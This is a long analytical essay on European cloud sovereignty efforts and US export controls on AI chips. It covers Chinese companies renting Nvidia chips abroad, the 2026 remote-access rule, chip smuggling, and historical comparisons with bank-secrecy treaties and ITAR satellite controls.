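In April 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, awarded four contracts for "sovereign" cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, also mentions a Dutch government agreement with the German provider StackIT. Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters have written sovereignty requirements into recent tenders.

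These contracts are real, so they are better evidence than any survey, but they are small. The Commission's contracts are worth at most €30 million a year, about 0.05% of what Europeans spent on cloud infrastructure in 2024. If the market grew in 2025 at the rate Synergy expected, shifting one percentage point of it would take contracts worth about 25 times as much.

Google will even earn something from them. One winning group, led by the Belgian company Proximus, uses S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, according to the European Commission (2026). None of the winners reached full sovereignty on the Commission's scale, according to The Stack's *Digital sovereignty is all the rage in Europe*.

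WIRED's *All the Ways Europe Is Ditching American Technology* documents dozens of other moves by governments, companies, charities and schools. Many involve software rather than rented computers. For example, the French government is replacing American office programs with its own, and the European Parliament has changed its default search engine. Two cases are closest to infrastructure as a service. The organisation that runs Belgium's .be web addresses plans to leave Amazon's cloud, and Finland reportedly decided not to put its election data there.

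Lists of departures easily miss decisions like Finland's, in which Amazon failed to gain a new customer rather than losing an existing one. In a market that grows by a quarter in a year, US providers could lose a good deal of future business this way before any existing customer moved its data.

Surveys suggest a much bigger change. Gartner (2025) found that 61 percent of the 241 IT leaders it surveyed in Western Europe expected geopolitics to increase their reliance on local or regional providers. But a company can rely more on a local provider and still spend more at Microsoft. A similar share, 56 percent, told the Cloud Security Alliance in 2013 that they would be less likely to use a US cloud. Computer Weekly's *Europe's sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026) identifies purchasing decisions as a bigger obstacle than the technology.

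### Rules that favour European clouds

European rules force some customers to leave US clouds and prevent others from ever using them. In the best-known case, France's cybersecurity agency certifies secure clouds under a scheme called SecNumCloud, and since 2021 French policy has steered sensitive government data towards certified providers. To protect against foreign law, a 2022 revision of the scheme requires providers to have their headquarters in the EU and limits non-EU ownership to 24 percent for any single shareholder and 39 percent in total.

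Microsoft and Amazon cannot meet those conditions through a French subsidiary, however well it guards the data, but they can license their technology to a company that meets them. Google's joint venture, S3NS, qualified this way. According to IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Reuters report, the certificate lets S3NS handle sensitive data for public bodies and regulated industries.

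The Commission wants to extend this approach to the whole EU. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published on 3 June 2026, would make governments assess how sensitive their public services are and buy cloud services to match. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out four levels:

- Level 1 requires infrastructure located in the EU.
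- Level 2 requires proof of independence from countries outside it.
- Level 3 adds conditions on European ownership, control and staff.
- Level 4 requires full control of the supply chain, with no interference from outside.

A US company with a data center in Frankfurt could meet the first level, but the third would exclude wholly owned American subsidiaries. How much business US providers lose would depend on how many services governments put in the upper levels. Ströbele Romero (2026) concluded in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the plans would not shut out US companies entirely. Uren (2026) expected little short-term effect in *Europe Wants to Wean Itself Off U.S. Tech*. The act is still a proposal, so it cannot explain any departures so far.

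### The reasons customers give

US rules do drive some Europeans away from US clouds, but the ones they mention are not identity checks or limits on computing power. Public accounts give these reasons instead:

- **American access to data.** Customers worry that US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to get data stored in Europe. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. Europeans also object to the surveillance law behind PRISM.
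- **Court rulings.** The EU's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and struck down its replacement in 2020, both times because of US surveillance. A lower EU court upheld a third arrangement in September 2025, but customers have reason to wonder how long it will last.
- **Sanctions.** The Trump administration imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and US companies may not serve people under sanctions. An executive of T-Systems, the IT arm of Deutsche Telekom, cites the court's loss of access to Microsoft services, according to IT之家. Microsoft denies that it ever cut off the court as a whole. WIRED reports that the court has since moved away from Microsoft's technology.
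- **Political threats.** Exoscale, a Swiss provider, has seen more customers wanting to leave clouds such as Amazon's, and its Danish clients named the dispute over Greenland as a reason, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Exoscale gains from such stories, but this one is specific enough to be credible.
- **Outages and concentration.** Recent failures at large providers reminded customers how much they depend on a handful of companies.
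- **Industrial policy.** In 2012, before Snowden, the Commission described its cloud strategy as a way of "better competing against the United States in particular", a line that Castro quoted. Verdict dates the first thoughts of leaving Microsoft in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein to about 15 years ago.

These accounts barely mention price, though it surely matters to many companies. Governments explain their decisions in public, while small firms that change web hosts do not, so the list covers ministries' reasons better than those of start-ups.

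The location of the moves is also evidence against limits on computing power as a cause. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put 17 of the EU's 27 members under its country limits, but it exempted France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium and Finland, where most of the moves described above took place. Austria and Switzerland, which were not exempt, have also sought alternatives. If the limits had been an important cause, most of the moves should have been in the restricted countries.

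The identity proposal never took effect, so it could have driven customers away only by adding to distrust. European buyers may have seen it as a sign of what the US government wanted to know about them. A cloud provider that records each customer's nationality can also cut off foreigners more easily, and an episode in June 2026 showed why that might worry European buyers.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 at the end of the month, according to Fortune (2026).

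European politicians called the order a "kill switch". Christakis argues convincingly in *The Anthropic episode* that Europe was not the target. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, and export-control law happened to be the quickest tool available. But if Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans while Europeans lost access. A European customer could reasonably see identity checks as a step towards making it possible to cut off only foreigners.

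The order is the strongest example of a US technology control feeding European distrust, but it concerned finished AI models rather than rented computers. Semafor described it as giving fresh urgency to the Commission's sovereignty plans. It could not have prompted those plans, because the Commission had published them nine days earlier.

### Would a European provider ask fewer questions?

Trade groups assumed in 2024 that foreign rivals could offer customers easier sign-up, which is partly true in Europe. EU law has no general equivalent of the proposed US customer identification program for cloud providers. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive does require accurate, verified registration data for web addresses, but it applies this rule to the companies that sell the addresses. French law requires hosting companies to keep certain details that customers give them, such as names and payment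 information, but does not require them to check a passport.

Many European providers check identity anyway, to keep out fraudsters and spammers. Hetzner, a large German host, asks some new customers for an identity document, and OVHcloud and Scaleway in France also ask for documents in some cases. These checks depend on risk, so many customers never encounter them. None of these companies must certify an identity-check program to a government every year.

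A customer who left Amazon to avoid showing a passport might therefore have to show one to Hetzner. The proposed US rule would still have burdened companies more, because they would have had to answer questions about their beneficial owners. The difference could be slight for an individual renting one small server.

### Domestic clouds in India and the Gulf

Governments outside Europe also want computing power under their own control, but most of them build it with American technology. India's national AI programme subsidises access to tens of thousands of AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, in data centers run by Indian companies. Google is also building a $15 billion AI hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh. In Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42 sells a sovereign cloud that runs on Microsoft's Azure.

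CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that the limits would push countries such as India and Saudi Arabia towards open-source AI, with China as the leading contributor. BIS dropped the rule before anyone could test the prediction. Since then, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have arranged to buy very large numbers of American chips, so their wish for control has not led them to avoid US suppliers.

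European sovereign clouds depend on US chips. Deutsche Telekom built its AI cloud for German industry around Nvidia processors, and the French AI company Mistral built its own cloud around them too. A customer who moves from Amazon to one of these providers may still be paying for American chips.

### Customers who do not come back

The failed forecasts of 2013 may be a poor guide to what happens next. Snowden's documents made customers afraid that Americans would read their data, and encryption dealt with much of that fear at little cost. Encryption can't stop an American company from switching off its service, so a customer who fears a shutdown needs a second provider, or at least a tested plan for moving to one. Markus Noga, chief technology officer of the German provider IONOS, told Reuters that customers value not having to worry about a one-click shutdown, according to IT之家. Noga has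 a commercial interest in saying this because IONOS sells an alternative to US clouds, but losing a service is a different risk from having data read.

Most customers stay because moving is expensive. A study commissioned by CCIA, a US industry association with an interest in a high estimate, put the cost to Europe of giving up American cloud services at €115 billion, according to ServerNews' *Цена суверенитета* (2026).

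The difficulty of switching also discourages customers from returning to US providers once they have left. A ministry that has spent three years moving its files and retraining its staff will not go back just because the US withdraws a rule. Certification schemes such as France's SecNumCloud can last even longer, since Congress cannot repeal them. Each departure also gives European providers revenue to invest and officials who will defend the choice. A series of US measures could therefore cause a lasting loss of customers, even if each measure was too small to make anyone leave on its own.

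Two developments make the loss less permanent. The EU's Data Act, in effect since September 2025, requires cloud providers to make switching easier and bans switching fees from January 2027. This will help Europeans return to Amazon as well as leave it. US companies are also adapting. According to IT之家, Google Cloud finds that public buyers increasingly ask who holds the encryption keys, whether the service can run independently and how they can leave. Joint ventures such as S3NS can satisfy many of these buyers while Google still supplies the technology.

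Public bodies and the regulated companies that serve them are the customers most likely to leave US clouds permanently because of distrust, but an identity check would bother them least. A Danish railway or a Dutch ministry has no reason to hide its identity and could prove it in minutes. The small private customers who would resent the check mostly care about price and convenience, and they can return as easily as they left.

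## What do Chinese companies do when rented US chips are closed to them?

European customers can choose whether to leave US clouds, but the US government wants to shut Chinese companies out. The important question for Chinese companies is whether they find comparable chips elsewhere.

### Renting abroad, 2023 to 2026

Chinese companies began renting chips soon after the 2022 export controls. The US government had blacklisted iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, in 2019. In 2023, iFlytek employees told the *Financial Times* that the company was renting the Nvidia A100 chips it could not buy. They described renting as expensive but workable, according to ForkLog's *Media*.

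Some of the early suppliers were American. ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in the United States, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*, which follows Gardizy's original report, *China's Nvidia Loophole*. China Telecom sought a similar deal, and Alibaba and Tencent reportedly talked to Nvidia about opening their own data centers in the United States. Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers outside China.

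Much of the business then went to Southeast Asia. According to 3DTested's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Chinese companies could train models abroad as long as someone else owned and ran the hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance were the best-known companies to do so.

The reported number of chips grew quickly. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. In March 2026 the newspaper reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Nvidia replied that the export rules allow such clouds outside the controlled countries "by design", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s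 ByteDance*.

Other cases were reported in 2026, mostly without quantities. A White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the AI company Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The *New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that by November Moonshot was looking for chips at European neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. Moonshot mainly wanted to run finished models but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

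Most of these accounts rest on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a reliable total, but they agree on who supplied the chips. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), the typical supplier by 2026 was an Asian company with a data center full of Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies dominated this rental market. If the market is closed, Nvidia loses a great deal of demand, while Amazon and Microsoft lose much less.

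For Chinese developers, renting Nvidia's newest chips is worse than owning them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that renters face small allocations, delays over long distances, limited freedom to customise the system and sometimes a queue. Companies that accept these drawbacks presumably have nothing better at home.

### What the 2026 rule restricts

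In August 2026, enforcement staff at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began listing the countries where Chinese companies were legally renting Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Three months later, the US government cut off much of that access. The 2026 remote-access rule carries BIS's name, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

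Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips abroad if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies.

The threshold is equal to a modest number of recent chips:

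| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach 12 million TPP | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 28 |

ByteDance's reported plan for Malaysia was 108 times the threshold. Renting 222 B300s for a year would cost about $14 million at late-November prices, a small sum for an AI company.

A cluster of this size is enough for research and for serving customers, but not for training the most advanced models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s. But a model that needs 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS set in the AI Diffusion Rule, would take about ten years to train if the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed.

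The rule counts only the computing power that goes to restricted customers, so a data center with 50,000 chips could rent 100 B300s to a Chinese company without a licence. Garcia Herrero writes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center, but that is true only of the data centers' total capacity.

BIS tried to stop companies from splitting a large rental into small ones. Morrison Foerster says the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This clearly covers two buildings used together to train one model, but it is less clear whether it covers a Chinese chatbot that runs on 200 chips in each of thirty unrelated data centers and sends each question to whichever is least busy.

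The rule also applies if a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese ones. The owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

Data centers that were already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS has limited power over existing rentals. A chip already running in Johor needs no further shipment, so the clearest threat BIS can make is to block future shipments.

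BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows each user, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters most for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems. It will be difficult to police, because customers can use the same chips to train language models. A data center would have to know what its customer was running, and ITIF told the Commerce Department in 2024 that cloud providers generally do not know this.

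The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The 2024 identity proposal had similar ownership questions, but this requirement depends on the chips a provider uses, whatever the provider's nationality. A Thai company that resents the questions can't avoid them by moving from Amazon to a Thai cloud if both use Nvidia chips. For large amounts of AI computing, this removes most of the alternatives that industry said customers would turn to.

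### How the rule could help US clouds

Separately from the threshold, the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted too high there. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent don't need this licence if the exporter reports the shipment.

Suppose Amazon and a Malaysian telephone company each want 5,000 B300s for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. Amazon can have them shipped once it completes the paperwork. The Malaysian company must apply to BIS, which may refuse, and wait for a decision. A Malaysian bank that needs computing power by the summer is then more likely to rent it from Amazon. French and Japanese cloud companies building in São Paulo face the same disadvantage.

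In this example, a US rule moves a third-country customer towards a US provider, the opposite of what industry usually predicts. How often this happens will depend on how quickly BIS handles licence applications. If licences take two weeks, Amazon gains little, but a nine-month wait could decide who builds the region's next generation of data centers. US clouds must also comply with the threshold, so they could not simply take over the Chinese tenants.

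US providers might, however, serve some Chinese customers at home. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A sale from Nvidia to a data center in Texas is not an export, so the new licence requirement does not apply. If ByteDance replaced its Malaysian chips with chips in Texas, a US rule would have brought a US provider a restricted customer. Oracle has had such business before, but it is unclear whether any US company would risk taking more of it in the current political climate.

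American customers may gain too. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Asian data centers that had counted on Chinese tenants are approaching US ones instead. The head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said they were "trying to broker it into the US" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The price of an hour on a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Some of that fall may have come before the rule, and one month's change in a young market could have other causes.

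The exemption also puts Malaysian companies at a disadvantage, because they now need Washington's permission to buy what their American competitors can buy freely in Malaysia. A government that values digital sovereignty will notice this difference. Malaysia was already considering Huawei chips for its national data project. The rule gives officials who favour Huawei a better argument than the AI Diffusion Rule did because, unlike that rule, it is in force.

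### The first responses

Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese rentals before the rule appeared. According to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 3 November that Nvidia had in recent months told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave the instruction orally and that its sales and regional teams check compliance. The instruction applies worldwide but only to future contracts.

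This limit was much looser than the one that followed. A cloud with 100,000 B300s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 220 times the amount the rule allows without a licence. Even so, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that foreign cloud providers said it would "definitely hurt business".

After the government made the rule public, Nvidia warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). It then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean news report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their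 chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* calls the halt in shipments temporary.

These reports support industry's claim that limits burden lawful customers. A halt in chip shipments to Malaysia affects a Malaysian hospital as well as the company that rents chips to Alibaba. But there is no evidence yet that the hospital has turned to a Chinese supplier, and it can still rent from a US company.

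SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $7.19 an hour, that would rent about 200,000 B300s for one year or 40,000 for five years. The count is the best available measure of the disruption, but a poor measure of how many customers moved to foreign providers. It combines delayed deals, which may go ahead once BIS grants a licence, with cancelled ones. It also does not separate Chinese tenants, whom the rule aims to remove, from other customers. To estimate what the rule cost US companies, one would need both breakdowns and would have to subtract any capacity that Americans rented instead.

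By 5 December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Suppliers and lenders had taken it seriously, but it is too early to tell what Chinese companies will do, because most of those already renting can keep their chips until at least February. BIS has also had little time to decide on licences, and if it granted them generously, the November panic would look excessive. Data on where customers in Malaysia and Brazil take their business won't appear for a year or more.

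### Replacements for the rented chips

Moonshot provides the clearest sign that Chinese companies have no good substitute for rented US chips. It usually releases a major model every six months. If it lost all its overseas computing power, it would expect to take a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Losing rented chips would matter less if Huawei could supply enough good ones in time. The forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not cause.

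Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year. The new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a source in the same article. But chips can explain only some of the delay, since Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping others from training models on their models' answers.

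Z.AI has also tried to use less computing power. On 23 November it released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and said that a new design let it perform as well as models three or four times its size. Chinese developers have often responded to shortages this way, and chip limits cannot stop them from doing so.

**Chinese chips.** Huawei was already selling all the chips it could make, so more orders from Chinese companies will not increase domestic production much in 2027. But those orders can raise prices and pay for new factories.

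SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This fits the rule, because training needs one large cluster, which is hard to rent without a licence, while a finished model can run on small groups of chips in many places. On hardware alone, the opposite would make more sense, since Huawei's chips are better value for running models than for training them. Whether companies can run models abroad this way on a large scale will depend on how BIS interprets "linked". There is no public evidence yet of Chinese companies splitting their rentals to stay below the threshold.

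**Smuggled chips.** Chip smuggling was widespread before the rule. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about 750,000 chips.

Nanos and colleagues call their public evidence, which comes from trade statistics, "infallible", but it is weaker than that. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, but China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it ships them. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore adds to the gap even if the trade is legal. The prices are more convincing, because servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion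 or more in 2026. Some of it could be legal, since Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China that year, although US conditions and Chinese reluctance limited those sales.

Individual cases are harder to confirm. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents in which Moonshot agrees to rent 32 B300 servers inside China, where the chips are banned. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, slightly more than the rule would let a foreign data center supply without a licence. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched".

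The rule may push more buyers towards smugglers, but it also makes smuggling harder. Many smuggled chips seem to pass through Malaysia and Indonesia, where shipments have stopped and future buyers will need licences. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of B300s already cost $2.8 million on the black market in early November. If smuggling can easily replace renting, the price should settle in 2027. A further sharp rise would suggest that demand has moved to the black market and supply has not kept up.

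### Industry's objections and the bill in Congress

Trade groups have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their comments. Nvidia, defending ByteDance's rentals, had already told Wccftech that export controls had given up the world's second largest commercial market to foreign competitors and that America "cannot afford to lose all of Asia next".

That is an exaggeration if applied to the 2026 rule. Data centers in Japan, South Korea and India can still buy Nvidia chips if they keep their Chinese business below the threshold or get a licence. Nvidia's claim about its own sales is more plausible. Chinese companies paid for many of the chips in Southeast Asia, and American customers might not want all of that capacity, particularly if it is far from their users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also warned that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives, which is plausible over several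 years.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster have raised a different objection, calling the rule's assertions about whether past rentals were legal "contestable". A Singaporean company that relied on BIS's old advice about cloud computing could reasonably feel that the United States had changed the rules retroactively, and might be more cautious about building its next data center around American chips. The lawyers also expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be important issues in the comments.

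The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips, while the present rule depends on the chips being shipped. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it was still pending in the Senate in mid-November.

Before they saw the rule, Chinese companies were already worried that a scandal involving Huang and suspicions of Chinese espionage would help the bill pass Congress, as The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) also reports. In early November some contacted data center operators about reserving chips, and one large Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to reserve capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The rush probably raised demand for rented chips just before the rule, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting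 the fall in prices afterwards.

The bill could matter more to US clouds than the rule. It would let BIS require licenses for Chinese customers' use of chips inside the United States, the one large market that the rule leaves open to them. If BIS used that power to close the market, US providers would lose Chinese customers whom the current rule may be sending to them. BIS would still have to write regulations before it could use the power.

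## What happened to customers under comparable rules?

It is too early to tell how many customers leave because of the US cloud rules, but other industries have had similar rules for years, and researchers have measured how customers responded. Bank deposits are the closest comparison for identity and reporting rules, while satellites, encryption software and chips are better comparisons for limits on computing power.

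### Bank deposits

In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened to sanction any tax haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. A French tax inspector with good reason to suspect someone of hiding money in Switzerland could then ask the Swiss for details of that person's account.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements to find out what depositors did in 13 havens. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, allowing for permanent differences between the pairs and for events that affected all of them, such as the financial crisis.

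Deposits covered by a treaty fell by about 11 percent. Some of the money belonged to companies with no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of it, as the authors assumed, they withdrew about 22 percent of their deposits. The treaties probably caused the drop, because deposits between banks, which the treaties did not concern, did not fall.

Most of the money seems to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in havens that had no treaty with it. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits rose 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the fall, because Johannesen and Zucman could detect only the fall when they allowed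 for yearly changes in each country and each haven.

These results support the second and third links in industry's argument, at least for customers with something to hide, some of whom found an alternative and moved because of the rule. They also support the fourth, since the money that moved went to the least cooperative havens. But nearly four-fifths of the evaders' money stayed where it was, although moving it took little more than a bank transfer. One likely reason is that the treaties posed little threat. The United States made only 894 requests under all its tax treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

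The Common Reporting Standard, which governments agreed in 2014, was a much stronger threat. Banks in more than 100 countries now report foreigners' accounts every year without waiting for a request. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) found that deposits in havens fell by 11.9 percent, or $46 billion, relative to deposits elsewhere once the havens had passed the necessary laws. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), which covered a longer period and more countries, estimated that automatic reporting reduced deposits by 25 percent.

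The United States did not join, and foreigners' deposits there rose by about $60 billion around the time reporting began. Depositors probably moved money there to avoid reporting, but the data do not track individual accounts. The rise was also larger than the fall that Casi and colleagues measured in the havens, so at least some of the money must have come from elsewhere.

Even so, the standard achieved much of its purpose. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello 2026) reports that people kept about as much wealth offshore as before but hid much less of it from tax authorities. In Denmark, reporting may have closed up to 70 percent of the offshore tax gap, though the effect may be smaller in other countries. Some owners avoided the rules, for instance by buying property in Britain, which banks did not have to report. This is evidence against assuming the fifth link, because a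 rule's gains can outweigh its losses even when it drives some customers away.

Few customers left a bank on the Isle of Man in response to automatic reporting. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked data on about 4,500 of its customers. After a government announced automatic reporting, companies whose owners lived in the affected country were around 10 percent more likely to close their accounts than other companies. Individuals did not react strongly to the announcement, but those at risk were around 3 percent more likely to close their accounts three months before a reporting period began. Some customers had no need to leave, because the rules made investment advisers, trust companies and similar firms, rather than the bank, responsible for reporting 81 percent of the relevant wealth, and customers controlled some of those firms.

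Depositors left because they feared what a government would learn, not because opening an account had become slower. Their behavior therefore tests ITIF's warning about fear of the US government, but not its warning about sign-up delays. The depositors who moved were probably mostly tax evaders, whose closest equivalents in the cloud are malicious users. A law-abiding Norwegian shipping company has much less to fear from identifying itself and would probably be less likely to leave.

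### Satellites after 1999

In the mid-1990s, two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes, and Congress worried that their help had also improved Chinese missiles. It ordered commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. The transfer took effect on 15 March 1999, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. A foreign television company that wanted an American satellite then had to wait for officials to license the export under those rules.

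European manufacturers saw an opportunity, and the French company Alcatel developed "ITAR-free" satellites. These supposedly contained no American parts on the weapons list, and customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. The US share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent (1996 to 1998) to 41 percent (2002 to 2005), according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014).

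Some customers said the rule was the reason. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive of Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite components, said the company had bought a lot of American material before the change and had since reduced its dependence on US suppliers. He called the delays in getting licences "unacceptable". The 2024 cloud filings contain nothing this specific.

Unlike the cloud companies, satellite makers estimated their losses. In a 2007 government study, US space companies said the ITAR process lost them $588 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The four-year total equalled about 17 percent of their foreign sales, according to Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*. A larger survey put the losses from export controls at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. As with the forecasts after Snowden's leaks, the industry's own figure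 was far higher. The Aerospace Industries Association claimed losses of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009 (quoted in SpaceDaily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*). All these figures depend on sellers' opinions of why they lost a sale.

The fall in market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Many satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. Hoffner points out that the usual before-and-after comparison is largely between two periods of strict control. A study reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* blamed the controls for most of a 30-point fall in 2000 alone, to 45 percent. A rule that took effect in March 1999 could have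 caused such a fall only if the study counted new orders rather than launches.

The decline had other causes. The telecoms crash bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar, and a third American company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned network. The dollar was strong, and mergers had left Europe with two large satellite makers, which Via Satellite's *European Satellite Builders Beat US Rivals* (2001) described as having "come of age".

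By 2013 the US share had recovered to 69 percent, a year before the US government moved most commercial satellites out of ITAR. Hoffner's conclusion that "ITAR-free" satellites had little effect is somewhat overstated. The revenue figures appear to include satellites that American companies built for the US government, which would not have bought French ones. The US share could therefore have recovered even if American companies had permanently lost some foreign customers.

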